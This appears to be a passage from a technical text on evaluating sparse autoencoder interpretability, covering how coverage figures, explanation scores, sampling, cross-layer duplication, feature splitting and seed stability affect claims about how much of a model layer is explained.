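The dictionary in the hypothetical layer explains 80% of the variance, and latents with passing labels carry 55% of the activation mass. The product of these two figures, 44%, doesn't measure how much of the layer is explained, or anything else. Neither does the 56% that results from using the 70% in place of the 55%.

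One problem is that latent directions overlap. For directions of length 1, the squared length of a reconstruction is

$$\Big\lVert \sum_i z_i d_i \Big\rVert_2^2 = \sum_i z_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} z_i z_j\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

The last term belongs to pairs of latents, and there is no unique way to divide it between them. In the earlier eight-latent dictionary, TopK with offsets of −1 reconstructs $x = (3, 1, 1.5, 0.5)$ from latents 1 and 5, both at 2. Each alone accounts for 64% of the squared length of $x$, but together they account for 96%, not 128%. Latent 5 carries half the activation mass, so if only latent 5 has a passing label, multiplying that half by 96% gives 48%, although latent 5 alone accounts for 64%.

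Activation mass also isn't proportional to variance. Two perpendicular latents with strengths of 1 and 3 have 25% and 75% of the mass, but 10% and 90% of the squared length.

Finally, a score isn't a share of variance. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines the SAEBench explanation score as the share of test passages for which the judge correctly predicts whether the latent is active. A label can therefore have a perfect score without indicating how strongly the latent activates. A squared simulation score is closer to a share of variance, but only for one latent's activity, and the prediction errors of overlapping latents can add up or cancel.

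A team can measure a single figure directly by keeping the latents with passing labels, fixing all the others at their average activity, and computing the FVU and added loss of the resulting reconstruction. If the FVU rose from 0.20 to 0.45 in the hypothetical layer, the latents with passing labels would account for 55% of the variance. That figure would still overstate how much the labels explain, since it uses the latents' true activity. A stricter test would replace the true activity with a simulator's predictions from the labels.

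### Scores from layer to layer

Explanation scores seem to vary with depth in opposite ways in early work on neurons and later work on SAE latents. OpenAI found that its method worked poorly on larger models and suggested that later layers may be harder to explain. Paulo and colleagues scored about 300 latents per layer in the wide residual-stream dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B. Detection and fuzzing scores were lowest in the earliest layers and stayed about the same after the first few.

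These results are compatible because both the units and the measures differ. OpenAI used simulation on MLP neurons, while Paulo and colleagues used detection and fuzzing on latents. A late-layer latent could score well on detection and fuzzing even if its activation strength is hard to predict. The measure may therefore explain part of the difference. When Cunningham and colleagues used simulation on latents in Pythia-70M, they found that in the later layers the latents lost most of their advantage over other directions. But that model has only six layers, so the comparison is weak.

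The low scores in early layers may partly reflect how explainers describe the latents there. One label in layer 0 of Gemma 2 9B covers proper and common nouns for "people, places, ideas, or concepts", and it gets 0.68 and 0.56 on the two scores. If the latent actually responds to a few word fragments, an explainer that tends to describe meanings could easily produce a label like this. Some differences between layers may also come from the SAEs, whose L0 is 66 at layer 6 and 38 at layer 7.

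A newer profile from Liu and colleagues shows how much the scores depend on the explainer's effort. In Gemma 2 2B, their first descriptions of what latents promote scored 0.230 at layer 0 and 0.468 at layer 24. After their agent revised the descriptions, the scores were 0.682 and 0.697. Their descriptions of how a latent's input relates to its output improved most at layer 18, from 2.62 to 3.94, but this only matched layer 0, while layer 24 reached 4.28. The latents they inspected also changed with depth, from word fragments, capital letters and punctuation at layer 0 to more abstract meanings at layer 18.

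There is no standard curve for adjusting one layer's figure to estimate another's. Averaging over layers can also hide the weak layers. If 40% of latents pass in the first four layers of a 42-layer model and 72% pass in the rest, the average is 69%. Anyone tracing how the model processes a word from the first layer onward has to go through those four layers, so a chart or table of all 42 is more useful than the average.

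### Scoring a sample or every unit

To estimate the passing share for a layer, a team doesn't need to score every latent. For a random sample of $n$ latents with a passing share $p$, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If 70% of a sample of 1,000 latents pass, the 95% margin of error is 2.8 percentage points. With 100 latents, it is 9 points. For the difference between two layers, each with a sample of 1,000, it is about 4 points. The size of the dictionary hardly affects the margin, so the same sample size works for 16,384 latents or a million.

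Published samples are often small. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) scored 100 neurons in a transformer designed to have sparse activity. Their mean score was 0.866, with a 95% interval of 0.82 to 0.91, compared with 0.667 for an ordinary model of the same width. A sample of 100 can establish a difference that large, but it is too small to detect the 2.3-point gap between dominant and other latents.

Sampling saves a lot of money. At the prices Paulo and colleagues give for Llama 70B, detection and fuzzing together would cost about $13 for 1,000 latents and $207 for all 16,384. For Gemma 2 9B's wider all-layer dictionaries, sampling 1,000 latents from each of the 126 SAEs would cost about $1,600, while scoring every latent would cost about $209,000.

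To estimate a mass-weighted share for a layer, it's better to draw latents with probability proportional to their activation mass. The unweighted share of latents that pass in a sample of 1,000 then estimates the mass-weighted share, with a margin of about 3 points. If a tenth of the latents carry half of the activation mass, a simple random sample of 1,000 gives a mass-weighted share only about as precise as an unweighted share from 360 latents.

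Scoring every latent is mainly useful for looking up particular latents. Suppose 20 of the 16,384 latents relate to tax fraud. A random sample of 1,000 would include about one of them on average, and none 28% of the time. An investigator who searches the labels for tax fraud needs to know whether those 20 labels are any good, which the layer average can't show. Individual scores often change between runs, so each of the 20 should have several scoring draws.

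### The same feature in successive layers

A figure for a whole model treats the latents in each layer as separate units, but many latents in different layers represent the same thing. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) found over 150 latents whose descriptions mention coffee across the 32 layers of Llama 3.1. Three of them, in different layers, have the same description, "references to coffee". A shared description doesn't prove that the latents are the same, but other evidence suggests that latents recur across layers. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) matched latents between layers of Gemma 2 by comparing their weights, and found that some persist over several layers. From the tenth layer on, the matched latents could stand in for a skipped layer with little loss. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier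 work found most latents in the residual stream change little from layer to layer.

Counting a persistent feature once in every layer can distort the passing share as well as the total. Suppose each of 32 layers has 200 latents. In every layer, 100 of them represent the same 100 persistent features, all with good labels, and the other 100 represent features found only in that layer, of which 40 have good labels. Then 70% of the latents pass, but only 1,380 of the 3,300 distinct features, or 42%, have good labels.

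The problem may be worse in larger models. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) trained a single SAE on the activations from every layer and found that the SAE's latents were more often active at several layers when the subject model was larger.

There is no agreed way to count distinct features. In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026), a new matching method found substantially more similar pairs than existing methods did, according to a language-model judge, so the number of duplicates depends on the method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that crosscoders remove duplicate representations, which avoids some of the counting. But the crosscoder that Zeng and colleagues tested used only 8.8% of its latents, and the unused ones may create another problem with the denominator.

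### Splitting and absorption

Wider dictionaries can raise scored coverage by splitting latents. A dictionary might have 100 latents, 70 of them with passing labels. In a wider dictionary, one of the failures, a vague latent for dates, is replaced by twelve latents, one for each month, and all twelve labels pass. Scored coverage rises from 70% to 74%, although the other 99 latents and their labels haven't changed. The labels for dates have improved, but the new figure counts dates twelve times instead of once.

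Some splits add latents without adding meanings. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* counts two latents as redundant when the cosine similarity of their decoder directions is at least 0.7. The most dominant quarter of latents had a median of 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average live latent. In standard ReLU SAEs, 26% of the ten most dominant latents had a redundant partner in that quarter.

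Redundant latents may be active in different places, which the study calls feature sharding. A dictionary might have one latent for color in descriptions of clothing and another for color elsewhere, with both adding nearly the same vector to the reconstruction. The study tested this on the latents for "the" and "whose" in Pythia-160M, which are rarely active together. On 18 prompts where neither was active, adding either latent's direction raised the logit of the same chosen word, by 0.56 and 0.61 on average. Both latents could have accurate labels, but a reader couldn't tell from the labels that their effects are so similar. In 21.5% of the pairs with similar decoder directions, the two latents were active at largely separate positions.

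The number of bad splits depends on how they are defined. The three experts who used *DECODE* ended up with only 18 to 57 of 16,384 latents classified as arbitrary splits. They were looking for pairs with no sensible boundary between them, so these counts aren't comparable with the redundancy figures.

Ordinary detection tests also usually miss feature absorption. In the earlier example, the latent for words beginning with S isn't active on "snake", but few random inactive passages contain that word. That latent and the one for "snake" can therefore both pass, and scored coverage can be 100%, even though someone who uses the general latent to find words beginning with S will miss every occurrence of "snake".

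Some evidence suggests that explanation scores don't reflect splitting and absorption. *C²R* (2026) introduces a training method to reduce both, and finds that the scores hardly change. It tested 128 latents per SAE with 15 passages per latent, so it could have missed a small change. Still, a high average score isn't evidence that a dictionary has little absorption, so a team has to measure absorption separately.

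### Dictionaries from different training runs

Retraining the same SAE with a different random seed gives a partly different set of units. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the seed. It counted a latent as reappearing in another run if the decoder vector of some latent in that run had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most latents appeared in either nearly all the runs or almost none.

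The study compared stable latents, which reappeared in at least 95% of runs, with unstable ones, which reappeared in at most 5%. The stable latents were active on 0.44% of tokens, compared with 0.18% for the unstable ones, and had better detection scores, with 4.5 times as many perfect scores. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. Removing a group of stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

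*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* removed random members of each group, so its result describes typical latents. A few extremely important latents could still be unstable, especially if they represent one run's way of dividing up PC1. The result therefore does not necessarily conflict with Delisle and Tan's finding that nearly all of the 50 most important latents in a GPT-2 dictionary had no close match in another run.

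As a group, the unstable latents span nearly the same part of activation space in every run, so they aren't simply noise, but each run divides that part up differently. Two teams could therefore explain the same part of a layer with different latents and labels, and both sets of labels could pass.

The amount of training data also affects which latents appear. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the latents strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Two full runs with different seeds wouldn't match perfectly either, so the smaller data budget doesn't explain all of the mismatch. Explanation scores didn't improve consistently with more data, and in several cases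 the smaller budgets scored higher.

Ghosh and colleagues also trained dictionaries on activations chosen to be as different from each other as possible, instead of on a random sample. This gave higher explanation scores in 79% of comparisons but worse reconstructions. A team that published only its scores could therefore make its results look better by training a dictionary that leaves out more of the layer.

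Papers on reproducibility also need to state their matching rule. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three measures for the same pair of SAEs: the average similarity of each latent to its closest counterpart, the share of latents with a counterpart above 0.7, and the share that pass a stricter one-to-one test on both encoder and decoder directions. It also counts a latent as alive if its own encoder and decoder directions have a cosine similarity above 0.1, without checking whether it ever activates, so a latent could count as alive here even if the usual rule would count it as dead.

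### What a coverage claim should report

- The subject model, the layers and sites covered, and each dictionary's width, L0, training data and seed.
- The number of latents in total, and how many are dead, labelled, scored and passing, with the rule for counting a latent as dead or too rare.
- The scoring method, threshold, explainer, scorer, test text and number of passages per latent.
- The mean score and the passing share for each layer, with the share weighted by activation mass as well as by count.
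- The sample size and margin of error, if the team didn't score every latent.
- The FVU and added loss as separate figures, with the formula and the tokens excluded.
- The results with shuffled labels and a randomized model, and how well individual scores repeat.
- The extent of absorption and of duplication within and between layers, and the share of latents that reappear with another seed, with the matching rule for each.
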